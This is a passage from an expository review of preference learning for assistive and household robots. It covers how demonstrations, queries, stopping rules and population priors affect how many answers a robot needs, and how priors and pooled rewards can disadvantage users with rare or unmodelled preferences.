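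One demonstration can replace many answers. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, uses a demonstration to narrow down the user's reward before the robot asks anything. In simulation, one demonstration and ten queries worked as well as 30 queries alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm.

Bıyık and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot should collect demonstrations before querying the user. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the user gives it, but seeing it first lets the robot choose better queries. A population prior also helps the robot choose queries, and it requires nothing from the user. The robot can use both by updating the prior with the demonstration.

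Bad demonstrations can mislead the robot, though. In the reaching task, which was the hardest to demonstrate, three demonstrations worked less well than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a physical arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 queries. People preferred the system with queries and thought its robot did the task better. They didn't find it easier to use, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query.

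*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with demonstrations that are good in some respects but neglect some features. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but forget about a person nearby. The robot detects which features the user neglected and resets its estimate for those to a flat prior. It keeps what it learned about the others, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Because it chooses questions by information gain, it then asks about the neglected features, and it tells the user to concentrate on them.

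In simulation, this was up to 30.8% better than the standard method when there were few queries. In a user study, the corrected prior and the explanations each helped, and using both worked best. But the robot assumes that people who receive an explanation ignore everything it doesn't mention. If the explanation is about distance from the person, and someone picks a path because it avoids the laptop, the robot will wrongly conclude that they care about that distance.

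Corrections require less planning from the user than demonstrations. If Ben pushes the arm away from his face, he shows that he prefers the new path to the one the robot had chosen, and the robot can treat this as an answer to a query for which he supplied one of the options. However, the robot has to do something he dislikes before he can correct it, and if he makes no correction, he may be content or may just not have bothered. Corrections are therefore better for refining a reasonable prior than for replacing one.

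Ratings are quick to give, as the questionnaire in the paralysis study showed, and they let a designer borrow methods from online shops and film services. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, treat socially appropriate behaviour as a recommendation problem. Their system predicts how someone would rate an action, such as vacuuming or starting a conversation, in a particular scene. It learns a short vector for each person, scene and action. Leaving out a term for the scene's content, the prediction is

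rating = Σ (person × scene × action) + person's offset + scene's offset + constant

where the sum runs over the numbers in the vectors. The person's offset captures how generous that person's ratings are in general.

The researchers tested StARS on two datasets. In one, 444 people each rated about 21 living-room scenes. Adding the personal part to the best scene-only model raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.31 to 0.57. In the other, 12 people each rated about 773 navigation scenes, and the correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.94.

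The gain on the first dataset is large, but differences in what people want may not account for all of it. Predictions also improve when the system learns that someone gives low ratings to everything, which doesn't change which action is best for that person. The researchers also held out individual ratings for testing rather than whole people, so the results show that a robot can fill in missing ratings for people it already knows, but not how many ratings it would need from someone new.

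### When to stop asking

The simplest rule is to stop when little uncertainty remains, for example when one type has a probability of 90%. If the prior is strong, this is risky for users with less common preferences. In the example with 20% errors, a single "doorway" answer raises the probability of that type from 70% to 90%. One in five users who want the robot next to them would give that answer by mistake, and the robot would stop after one question with the wrong type.

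*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers people's values from survey answers to personalise a language model. It picks the questions whose answers best predict those it will need later, and stops when the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of what the best one was worth at the start. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement gained from using all the answers. Standard adaptive testing, which stops when its estimate is precise enough, kept at most 42%.

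For a robot, it often makes more sense to consider the expected loss from a wrong choice. In the earlier example, the wide pass is better for Cleo if her distance weight is above 4, and the rewards of the two passes differ by 0.6 for each point between her weight and 4. The table shows how much reward the robot can expect to lose per delivery by choosing a pass now rather than after learning her exact weight.

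| Cleo's answers | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of the wrong pass | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 16% | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 50% | 0.169 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.025 |

After four answers, the robot is less uncertain about Cleo, but the expected loss has more than tripled because her estimated weight is now at the value where the two passes are equally good. A rule based on uncertainty would bring the robot closer to stopping, while one based on loss would keep it asking questions. The loss also adds up over deliveries, so a robot that brings the salt every day should ask more questions than one that brings it only once.

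The user's patience also limits the questioning. In both papers by Bıyık and colleagues, each question has a cost, such as the time it takes or the number of similar questions the user has already answered, and the robot stops asking when no question would provide more information than its cost. The designer has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the user's time is worth. In simulation, the researchers tuned the cost on 100 artificial users, and the rule then ended the questioning close to the best moment for 100 others.

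Their proof that this rule is optimal considers only lists of questions fixed in advance. If later questions can depend on earlier answers, the rule can stop too early. In the example of users who never make mistakes, suppose each question costs 0.885 bits. The doorway question yields only 0.881 bits, so the robot asks nothing. But if it asked about the doorway, and about sides only when the user said "next to me", it would gain 1.157 bits from an average of 1.3 questions, at a cost of 1.151 bits. The difference is tiny, but it again arises because the rule overlooks a follow-up question that only a minority of users need.

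A robot shouldn't stop asking questions permanently, because people change their minds. Silver and colleagues simulated a robot that cooked for someone whose tastes shifted every 3,000 steps. When the robot kept all its old feedback, it got worse after each shift. It recovered quickly when it discarded the feedback at each shift, and less smoothly when it discarded the feedback every 1,000 steps. A robot with a population prior could return to that prior after discarding feedback, and a run of corrections from the user would be a good reason to start asking again.

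## How many answers a shared prior saves

For a single reward weight that the robot reads directly but noisily, the saving has a simple formula. After n answers, the estimate has a variance of σ²/(n + n0) if the robot starts from a population prior, and σ²/n if it starts from nothing. To reach a target variance v, it therefore needs

σ²/v − n0 answers with the prior, and σ²/v answers without it

A shared prior of strength n0 saves n0 answers, whatever the target. The table uses σ = 2 and n0 = 4, the values from Cleo's distance weight.

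| Target variance | Answers without the prior | Answers with the prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 36 | 1.1 |

With the same prior, the robot needs a fifth as many answers for a rough estimate as it would without the prior, but almost as many for a precise one. A claim that a prior cuts questions by some factor therefore means little without a target precision. If the target variance is above the population variance, which is 1 here, the robot needs no answers, and the prior saves fewer than four.

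The robot saves n0 answers for each weight, so with n0 = 4 and ten uncorrelated weights it saves about 40. It saves more if the weights are correlated. Suppose the speed and distance weights have a correlation of −0.6, and the robot already knows a user's distance weight. The remaining variance of the speed weight falls from 1 to 0.64, which raises n0 for that weight from 4 to 6.25.

More training users can't raise the saving above n0, because n0 depends only on how noisy the answers are and how much people differ. If ten people have answered five times each, the estimated population mean has an error variance of 1.8/10 = 0.18, and the saving is still 4/1.18 = 3.4 answers. This assumes the designer knows how much people differ, which is hard to estimate from ten people.

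Entropy sets a minimum on the number of answers the robot needs, however well it chooses its questions. An error-free choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. If users answer wrongly 20% of the time, that maximum falls to 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, where 0.72 is the entropy of the mistakes. Telling eight equally common types apart takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the robot needs at least about 11 answers on average to be nearly certain of a user's type.

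A population prior lowers this floor only if some types are more common than others. If 70% of people belong to one type and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.72 bits and the floor is about six answers on average. People of the common type need roughly two answers, and everyone else needs roughly 16.

Answers that carry more information also reduce the minimum number needed. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) asked people wearing a robotic exoskeleton to compare each way of walking with the previous one and to label it with a category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". A label from r categories carries up to log₂ r bits, or 1.58 bits for three categories.

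### How long the head start lasts

*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how much a good starting point helps over a long series of decisions. The paper's system decides which facts about a user an AI assistant should store, and it learns whether a fact was useful only if it stored that fact. Similarly, a kitchen robot that decides whether to interrupt Cleo with a message finds out whether she wanted the message only by sending it.

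The regret is the total value that the system loses over T decisions compared with one that knew the user's true weights. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of delayed feedback, it grows no faster than

min(T × ε, d × √T)

where d is the number of features and ε is the distance between the starting weights and the user's true weights. The first term is smaller early on, when the system relies on the prior. The second takes over once the system has learned enough from the user. The two are equal at T = (d/ε)², which is 400 decisions for two features and ε = 0.1. The missing constants make that number unreliable, but the scaling is informative. If a user is twice as far from the starting weights, the prior improves the guarantee for only a quarter as long.

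Ji and colleagues split ε into the user's distance from the population and the designer's error in estimating the population. Collecting data from more people reduces only the estimation error. A robot that never adapts keeps losing value at the same rate, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

### A twentyfold saving on new tasks

Hejna and Sadigh reported one of the largest savings in answers for a robot. They pre-trained a reward network on ten tasks with MAML, then gave it a twentieth as many answers on six new tasks as they gave PEBBLE, which also learns from preference queries but uses no data from earlier tasks. Whenever new answers arrived, they reset the network to its pre-trained weights and adapted it again to all the answers so far.

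| New task for the simulated arm | Answers with pre-training | Answers for PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a window | 200 | 4,000 |
| Closing a door | 200 | 4,000 |
| Unlocking a door | 500 | 10,000 |
| Pressing a button | 500 | 10,000 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 |

With pre-training, the arm succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. It did as well as an arm trained on the true reward on every task except pressing the button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller budgets, but on three tasks even half the smaller budget was nearly enough for the pre-trained arm. Resetting to the pre-trained weights also helped, since a version that started from them but never reset did worse.

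A person can give a hundred answers but not 4,000, so Hejna and Sadigh could also test their method with human answers. One expert, who knew the method and the tasks, gave 36 to 100 answers per policy. Each task took the expert between 22 minutes and an hour, with four policies training in parallel, two with their method and two with PEBBLE. PEBBLE couldn't learn to close the window from so few answers. On the window and door tasks, the expert also skipped fewer questions and made fewer mistakes with the pre-trained reward, because the arm moved towards the objects sooner and its movements were easier to tell apart. A prior can therefore save answers by improving the questions as well as the first guess of the reward.

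Hejna and Sadigh list the door task as a case in which pre-training constrained the reward too much. An arm can close a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE made real progress on the task, but the pre-trained reward encouraged the arm to take hold of the handle first.

In another test, four people who knew about robot learning, including the expert, each gave 48 answers per policy to teach a simple simulated arm where to reach. All four got a better policy with pre-training. Results began to decline when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

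The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a physical Franka arm, using scripted answers. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of a run.

| Task | Scripted answers | With pre-training | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 200 | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 200 | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing a block, first goal | 2,000 | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
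| Pushing a block, second goal | 2,000 | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Pre-training helped with every goal, but neither method's average met the researchers' standard of success, which was 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

The training data varied only the task, so the factor of 20 doesn't predict how many answers a robot would save with a new person. All the answers used to calculate it also came from scripted users. In the tests with people, both methods got the same number of answers, so nobody measured how many more PEBBLE would have needed. The researchers also scored the participants' answers against a reward that the task defined, so the participants weren't expressing their own wishes.

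The factor also leaves out the labels used for pre-training. Hejna and Sadigh used 25 variations of each of the ten tasks and 6,000 labelled comparisons for each variation, or 1.5 million labels in all. The six new tasks then needed 4,900 answers instead of 98,000, an average saving of about 15,500 per task. If a training label counts the same as a later answer, it would take about 97 new tasks to save as many answers as pre-training used. A program supplied the training labels for free, and fewer might have been enough, but a designer who needs people's answers can't ignore them.

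### What people have to give without a prior

Exoskeleton studies provide some of the best data on how many answers a robot needs from a new user without a shared prior, because most researchers start each person without anyone else's data. They also try hard to keep the number of trials low, since the wearer has to walk with each setting to judge it.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, looked for the step length that each of three able-bodied people found most comfortable. After each walk, the person compared it with the one before and could ask for longer or shorter steps. After five walks, the algorithm had narrowed 15 possible lengths to a small range. After 20 walks, it predicted how each person would rank three of the lengths in a blind test.

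Later methods handle more settings. The one in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* searches along one line through the possible settings at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds of comparisons, with 90.7% accuracy in validation. They chose not to use other people's data, arguing that it is expensive to collect, especially from patients in rehabilitation, and that models trained on it generalise poorly to new people.

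People can also search for their preferred settings themselves. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, gave 11 people a remote control to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton and let them stop when they were satisfied. This took 10.9 minutes on average. The median number of settings tried was 30.5, with a range of 16 to 111.

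A prior can't save more answers than these people gave, so the most it could save for an exoskeleton with a handful of settings is typically 20 or 30 trials. The participants' preferences varied widely, but the spread was 38% to 44% smaller for one timing than for the other three. Schäfer and colleagues suggest narrowing that timing's range or fixing its value to make tuning faster. If people judge all four equally reliably, a prior would save about three times as many answers on that timing as on each of the others, because n0 is inversely proportional to the population's variance.

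Another way to save answers is to reuse the same person's answers from other conditions. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, shared each person's feedback between similar walking speeds or loads. In their reanalysis of data from nine healthy adults, sharing with five trials per condition did as well as learning each condition separately would have done with about eight trials for the ankle exoskeleton and about six for the elbow one. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing made the estimates worse. A prior over people carries a similar risk if their preferences have little in common.

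### Giving new people a head start

At least one exoskeleton trial used data from earlier users to give new people a head start. The University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023) describes a system for ankle exoskeletons with four settings. In an earlier study, people had explored two of those settings on a touchscreen until they found a combination they liked. The researchers trained a neural network on that data to rank candidate settings. For each new person, an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on earlier users' favourites, the network ranked them, and the person compared the top-ranked candidate with their previous choice.

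Each of the 14 participants made 50 choices, and most had settled on one setting by about the 45th. In a final test, participants preferred their own setting to randomly generated ones about 90% of the time. The researchers' data record, *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), lists 13 people with three trials each and reports that rate as 88%.

| Study | Used earlier users' data | Settings tuned | Effort per person |
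|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues | No | 1 | 20 walks |
| Liu and colleagues | No | 6 | 20 rounds |
| Schäfer and colleagues | No | 4 | 30.5 settings (median) |
| University of Michigan | Yes | 4 | About 45 choices |

The trial with a prior used the most answers, but this doesn't show that the prior was useless. The studies used different devices, algorithms and stopping rules, and the earlier users had explored only two of the four settings. The Michigan trial had no group that started without the prior, so it can't show how many answers, if any, the prior saved. Random settings were also a weak baseline in the final test, since the average earlier user's favourite might have beaten them nearly as often.

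*Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* describes a system that asks no questions and instead uses measurements to infer which settings help a person most, after they walk on a treadmill for 30 seconds with each. However, people don't always prefer the most helpful setting. Schäfer and colleagues found that changing the preferred timings by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the energy saved, so people's preferences apparently also depended on something else.

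The most direct evidence of a saving with new people comes from typing in virtual reality. *Continual Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Liao, Streli and colleagues, 2025) adjusted a virtual keyboard to each person using a model trained on previous users, and adaptation took less time as the number of previous users grew. Dennler and colleagues also tested their learned features on new people, but didn't measure how many answers the features saved. No robot trial appears to have measured the saving directly by randomly assigning new people to start with or without a population prior.

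### When learning across users adds nothing

A robot may adapt well to new people without having learned anything useful from earlier ones. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) found this with a language model with fixed weights in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*. They sought a single written instruction, or prompt, to help the model turn any user's history into a useful profile. An algorithm repeatedly rewrote the prompt using results from 40 training users, and the researchers kept the version that worked best for another 30. They tested it on two tasks, with 200 new users for each. One was to predict how a user would categorise a news article, and the other was to predict how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a product.

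| Method | News categories, accuracy | Product ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Profile of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| User's profile, original prompt | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| User's profile, learned prompt | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| User's profile, prompt learned from mismatched histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 relevant examples from the user's history | 79.0% | 0.250 |

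The user's own history greatly improved the predictions, but the learned prompt was no better than the handwritten one it started from. To find out why, the researchers repeated the training with the histories mixed up, so that the model built each training user's profile from somebody else's data. The resulting prompt did about as well on new users. Mixing up the histories also made no significant difference to the score used to optimize the prompt, so the algorithm had almost no signal for learning how to adapt to a person.

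With 200 users and one test item each, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points. It also tested only one kind of shared knowledge, a general instruction in words, which a language model may not need. A hierarchical prior records what people want and how much they differ, so this result doesn't imply that such a prior would fail. The learned prompt did beat no personalisation by 12 percentage points, and a designer who had made only that comparison might have credited the gain to learning across users.

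Ji and colleagues showed in an experiment on an AI assistant's memory that numerical weights can transfer between users. They used computer-generated conversation histories for 20 users and trained each user's starting weights on the other users. The table gives the percentage of useful facts still in the assistant's memory when it needed them, for three memory sizes.

| Method | 120 facts | 500 facts | 1,000 facts |
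|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 20.2% | 50.8% | 73.8% |
| Learn from this user only | 20.8% | 51.2% | 74.4% |
| Prior without adaptation | 24.7% | 55.2% | 75.0% |
| Prior with adaptation | 25.2% | 56.1% | 76.5% |

With the two smaller memories, most of the gain came from the prior before it had adapted to anyone. With the largest memory, adaptation contributed more than the prior alone. Bose and colleagues, who studied a chatbot's explanations, also found that most of the gain came from the prior before adaptation. Performance kept rising as Ji and colleagues increased the number of training users from one to 15, probably because their model had many more weights to estimate than the kitchen example, which had only one.

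### A fair test

To measure how many answers a shared prior saves, a designer should set some users aside before fitting anything, then compare the adapted prior with three baselines on those users. The first is a pooled reward fitted to all the training users' answers at once. The second is an individual reward learned only from the new user's answers. The third is the prior without adaptation, which shows how well the robot could do without asking the new user anything.

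The Gaussian model shows why all of these are needed. The table gives the expected squared error in a new user's distance weight after different numbers of answers, with σ = 2, τ = 1 and a known population mean. In this simple model, the pooled reward and the unadapted prior are identical.

| Method | 0 answers | 1 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, or prior without adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
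| Individual reward | – | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Prior adapted to the user | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Prior adapted to someone else's answers | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.90 |

After one answer, the adapted prior's error is a fifth of the individual reward's, but only 20% lower than if the robot had asked nothing. After 36 answers, the adapted prior is far better than the pooled reward but hardly better than the individual one. On one of Kim and colleagues' simulated robots, separate rewards likewise did best on average once there were many labels.

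The individual reward catches up with the pooled reward after exactly n0 answers. A designer can therefore run an experiment and estimate the saving from where the two curves cross, although real curves will be less tidy.

With a meta-learned reward, the starting weights may be useless until the robot adapts them, so the unadapted prior can differ greatly from the pooled reward and the designer has to test both. The last row of the table is a control similar to Byrne and colleagues' mismatched histories. If a robot does as well with a stranger's answers as with the user's own, its advantage doesn't come from adapting to that user.

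Every method should get the same number of answers from each person, counting skipped questions towards the total, as Hejna and Sadigh did. If the questions are fixed in advance, one set of answers from each person can be used for every method. Baek and colleagues did this when they compared separate, pooled and shared learning. If the robot chooses its own questions, each person needs a separate session for each method, in random order, because the best question depends on the robot's current estimate of what the person wants. People should then compare the resulting behaviours, along with the behaviour that suits the average user, without knowing which method produced each one.

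The designer should report results for several numbers of answers, along with how many answers were needed to train the prior. In the kitchen example, 200 people each gave five answers about the distance weight, for a total of 1,000. The prior saves each new user about four answers, so it reduces the total only after about 250 new users. Some users will benefit more than once because, as Bose and colleagues point out, even someone with a long history is effectively a new user when a task depends on preferences they have never expressed. A company with thousands of customers would soon save more answers than it collected for training, but a care home with 12 residents would do better to use a prior trained elsewhere or ask each resident a few more questions.

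## When the prior pulls the robot toward the majority

The number of answers that a prior saves is an average over users, so a robot can do well on it while serving some people worse than it would with no prior. The prior may pull a user's estimated weights toward the population mean, or make the robot slow to recognise a rare type of user. More answers eventually correct both problems, but they can't help if the model has no way to express what a user wants.

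### The pull toward the mean

Take the Gaussian model of the distance weight, and suppose a user's true weight is a distance d from the population mean μ. With n answers, the robot's estimate is (n × ȳ + n0 × μ) / (n + n0), which on average misses the true weight by n0 × d / (n + n0). Noise in the answers adds a variance of nσ² / (n + n0)². The expected squared error is the squared miss plus this variance:

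error with the prior = (n0²d² + nσ²) / (n + n0)²

Without a prior, the robot uses the user's own average, which has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The prior therefore harms this user if

(n0²d² + nσ²) / (n + n0)² > σ²/n

Multiplying by (n + n0)² and subtracting nσ² gives

n0²d² > σ² × (2n0 + n0²/n)

Dividing by n0² and replacing n0 with σ²/τ² leaves a simple threshold:

d² > 2τ² + σ²/n

The table uses the earlier values of σ = 2 and τ = 1, with a population mean of 3.

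| Answers | Error without a prior | Average user (weight 3) | Unusual user (weight 5) | Very unusual user (weight 6) | Share of users harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.16 | 2.72 | 5.92 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 8% |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 13% |
| 36 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 15% |

The share of users the prior harms rises with every answer and approaches 16%. A single answer is so noisy that even a poor prior improves the estimate for nearly everyone. Once the user's own answers give a good estimate, the remaining pull toward the majority does more harm than good for more users, but the harm to each becomes small. For the user with a weight of 6, the prior adds 1.92 to the squared error after one answer and only 0.07 after 36.

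With more weights, nearly everyone is unusual in some way. If a robot estimates ten independent weights from four answers about each, the prior makes at least one estimate worse for 58% of users, but it increases the total error across all ten for fewer than one in 1,000. A lower total error may matter little to a user if the prior worsens the estimate of the weight they care about most.

An error in a weight affects the user only if it changes what the robot does. In the earlier example with a speed weight of 6, the wide pass is better for anyone with a distance weight above 4. For a user with a distance weight of 6, the robot's average estimate passes 4 after two answers. For a user with a distance weight of 4.5, it takes eight answers. The less unusual user gets the wrong pass for longer, but loses only 0.3 points of reward per delivery instead of 1.2. If the robot makes one delivery per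 answer, each user loses about 2.4 points in total.

These percentages assume that the new user comes from the same population as the training users. Suppose the designer fitted the prior to students, and older people have a mean weight of 5 with the same spread. After four answers, the prior harms 61% of the older group instead of 8%.

Noisy answers also keep the robot close to the majority for longer. If the noise in a user's answers is twice as large, n0 rises from 4 to 16, so the robot needs 16 answers instead of four to move halfway from the population mean to the user's own average. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* warns that speech recognition errors and limited communication devices could distort what people with severe speech impairments tell a robot. The robot should give the prior more weight when answers are noisy, but some of the people with the most unusual needs will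 then wait longest for it to adapt.

### When a user's type is rare

Suppose 5% of users want the robot to speak before it approaches, and the other 95% want it to stay silent. On any question that separates the two types, users give their own type's answer 80% of the time, so each answer favours the type it matches by 4 to 1.

The odds start at 19 to 1 against the rare type. Two answers consistent with the rare type multiply its side of the odds by 16, which leaves the majority type ahead by 19 to 16. A third makes the odds 64 to 19 in favour of the rare type, a probability of 77%.

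Real sequences contain mistakes. Each mistake cancels one correct answer, so an answer moves the log odds by 0.6 × log 4 on average, and they reach even after

log 19 / (0.6 × log 4) = 3.5 answers

However, the odds move in whole steps, so the rare type becomes the most likely only when correct answers outnumber mistakes by three, which takes five answers on average. The table shows how often the robot ranks the right type first.

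| Answers | Equal starting odds, either type | Population prior, common type | Population prior, rare type | Population prior, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 3 | 90% | 99% | 51% | 97% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% | 74% | 98% |
| 9 | 98% | 99.7% | 91% | 99% |

In every row, the prior raises the robot's overall accuracy but lowers its accuracy for the rare type. A designer who looks only at the last column would miss this drop.

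Rarity alone adds surprisingly few answers to the number a robot needs. A type with a share of one in 1,000 needs a lead of five correct answers, which takes just over eight answers on average. Unreliable answers increase the number much more. If users give their own type's answer only 60% of the time, the type with a 5% share needs about 40 answers. These counts include only questions on which the types differ, and a robot that chooses questions by information gain tends to leave the questions that distinguish a minority until late.

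### When the model can't express the wish

Dora feels unsafe when the robot passes on her left. Her speed weight is 6 and her distance weight is 3, like the average user's, but she also gives 2 points to any pass on her right. The robot's reward function only has features for speed and distance.

In Dora's kitchen, the wide pass is on her right and the quick pass is on her left. The wide pass is 0.6 m farther from her and 0.4 m/s slower, so ignoring side, it scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6 points relative to the quick pass. The difference in side adds 2 points, so she picks the wide pass 80% of the time. The robot can fit these choices only by raising its estimate of her distance weight. The table shows what it learns if it already knows her speed weight and her answers split in the expected proportions.

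| Dora's answers | Estimated distance weight (true value 3) | Standard deviation | Robot's confidence that the wide pass is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.73 | 72% |
| 100 | 5.9 | 0.36 | over 99.9% |

The standard deviation falls because it measures only how well the answers determine the weight, assuming the features are right. The estimate moves away from the truth and settles near 6.3, the value that best approximates her interest in sides.

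Nobody will notice the error while the furniture stays where it is, because the robot keeps choosing the pass that Dora likes. If she rearranges the kitchen so that the wide pass goes by on her left, she will choose that pass only 7% of the time, but the robot will almost certainly take it. Before it asked her any questions, the robot would have taken the quick pass, which is the right one in the new layout.

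A robot that learned from Dora alone with the same two features would make the same mistake. The population matters because it often determines which features, user vectors or types the robot can use. A strong starting point can also hinder adaptation even when it rules nothing out, as it did when Hejna and Sadigh's pre-trained arm had to close a door.

Sometimes the reward function lacks a term for a combination of features. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gives the example of a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it could startle them. A weighted sum fitted to the two separate preferences will score a fast, silent robot highest, and further answers about speed alone or sound alone will only reinforce that ranking.

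The best-known account of confidence rising in this way comes from self-driving cars. In *We Count*, a talk on disability and machine learning, Treviranus describes testing models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. In 2015, she tested them on a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, and all of them would have driven on and run her over. The developers asked her to come back once the models had learned from more data about people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models made the same decision with greater confidence because they had learned that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

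*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the disability-rights group DREDF, recounts the test and calls this kind of evidence anecdotal. The test also concerns predicting movement, not learning rewards, but it illustrates well why more data about a group may not help an unusual member of it.

Treviranus also argues that unusual needs are scattered. In her illustration, which isn't based on measurements, about 80% of people's needs are close together in the middle fifth of the space of possible needs, and the rest are spread across the remaining space. If this is roughly right, atypical users differ from each other as much as from the majority, and a designer can't serve them by adding one more user type.

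### When one group supplies most of the answers

Pooling everyone's answers into one reward function gives the most influence to whoever answers most. Lin and Brown (2026) studied what such a reward function retains from each group in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. In their model, each user's reward is the sum of a personal part, such as a preferred speed, and a penalty of K per unsafe action that is the same for all users.

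Their first theorem concerns safety. If a behaviour lasts L steps and the personal part of the reward stays between −r and r per step, two behaviours can differ by at most 2Lr in personal reward. With ten steps and r = 1, that is 20 points. If the penalty for a collision is more than 20 points, everybody prefers any collision-free path to any path with a collision. A single reward function learned from unlimited answers will then rank every safe behaviour above every unsafe one, however unequal the groups are.

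The second theorem covers behaviours that users disagree about. It uses an earlier result that a pooled reward function ranks options by their Borda count, meaning the average share of comparisons that each option wins. The pooled ranking is identical to one group's ranking if that group's share of the data exceeds

(T − 1) / (T + N)

where T is the number of behaviours. N is found by taking each pair that users disagree about, counting the behaviours that the group ranks between the two, and keeping the smallest count.

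The kitchen robot has three passes. Ana ranks them quick, middle, wide, and Ben ranks them in reverse, so T = 3, N = 0 and the threshold is two thirds. A group that gives more than that share of the answers is guaranteed to prevail, but a smaller share can be enough. If 51% of the answers come from people like Ana and 49% from people like Ben, the quick pass wins 51% of its comparisons, the middle pass 50% and the wide pass 49%. The pooled ranking is exactly Ana's, and the answers from people like Ben have no effect on the order. With many behaviours, the guarantee can require a much larger share. If T = 1,000 and users disagree about two behaviours that the group ranks next to each other, it applies only above 99.9%.

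Lin and Brown tested both predictions with scripted users. One group supplied 10,000 sets of 16 comparisons, ten times as many as any other group. In one simulation, the majority wanted a rolling ball to stay still, a minority wanted it to move at a speed of 5, and everyone wanted it to stay between two walls. The pooled reward function scored safe movements above unsafe ones, as the first theorem predicts. Among safe movements, it over-rewarded those the majority preferred.

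The researchers then trained simulated robots on new tasks, using a mixture of the pooled reward and a task reward that ignored safety. When the pooled reward made up 90% of the mixture, the robots stayed safe on every task but did well only on tasks that matched the majority's goal. At 10%, they earned high task rewards but broke the safety rules on many tasks.

The table gives averages over six environments and a range of mixtures. A task score of 1 equals the score of a robot given the true safety rule, and a safety cost of 1 equals the cost for a robot that ignored safety. Task scores above 1 are possible because breaking the rule can make a task easier. The alternative method learns a vector for each user's preferences, as in Variational Preference Learning, and combines the resulting behaviours to do a new task.

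| Training on the new task | Method | Task score, equal groups | Task score, one dominant group | Safety cost, equal groups | Safety cost, one dominant group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From recorded data | Pooled reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| From recorded data | User vectors | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| With new practice | Pooled reward | 1.15 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| With new practice | User vectors | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

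With new practice, the dominant group lowered the pooled reward's task score by more than a quarter and left its safety cost almost unchanged. The effect on task score varied widely between environments. A simulated swimmer's score fell from 1.27 to 0.34, while a ball that had to reach a target location scored 0.53 in both cases. User vectors were nearly unaffected. This agrees with the results of Poddar and colleagues' bowl task, in which user vectors preserved minority choices that a single reward had ignored.

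The experiment is good evidence that pooling can preserve a shared rule while distorting goals, but it doesn't show that people share such a rule, because the researchers wrote the same penalty into every scripted user's reward. Lin and Brown acknowledge this and leave testing with real people's answers to future work. They also found that randomly reversing some answers made the user-vector method less safe but hardly affected its task performance, so mistakes in real answers might make the robot worse at following the shared rule before they affect how well it does the task.

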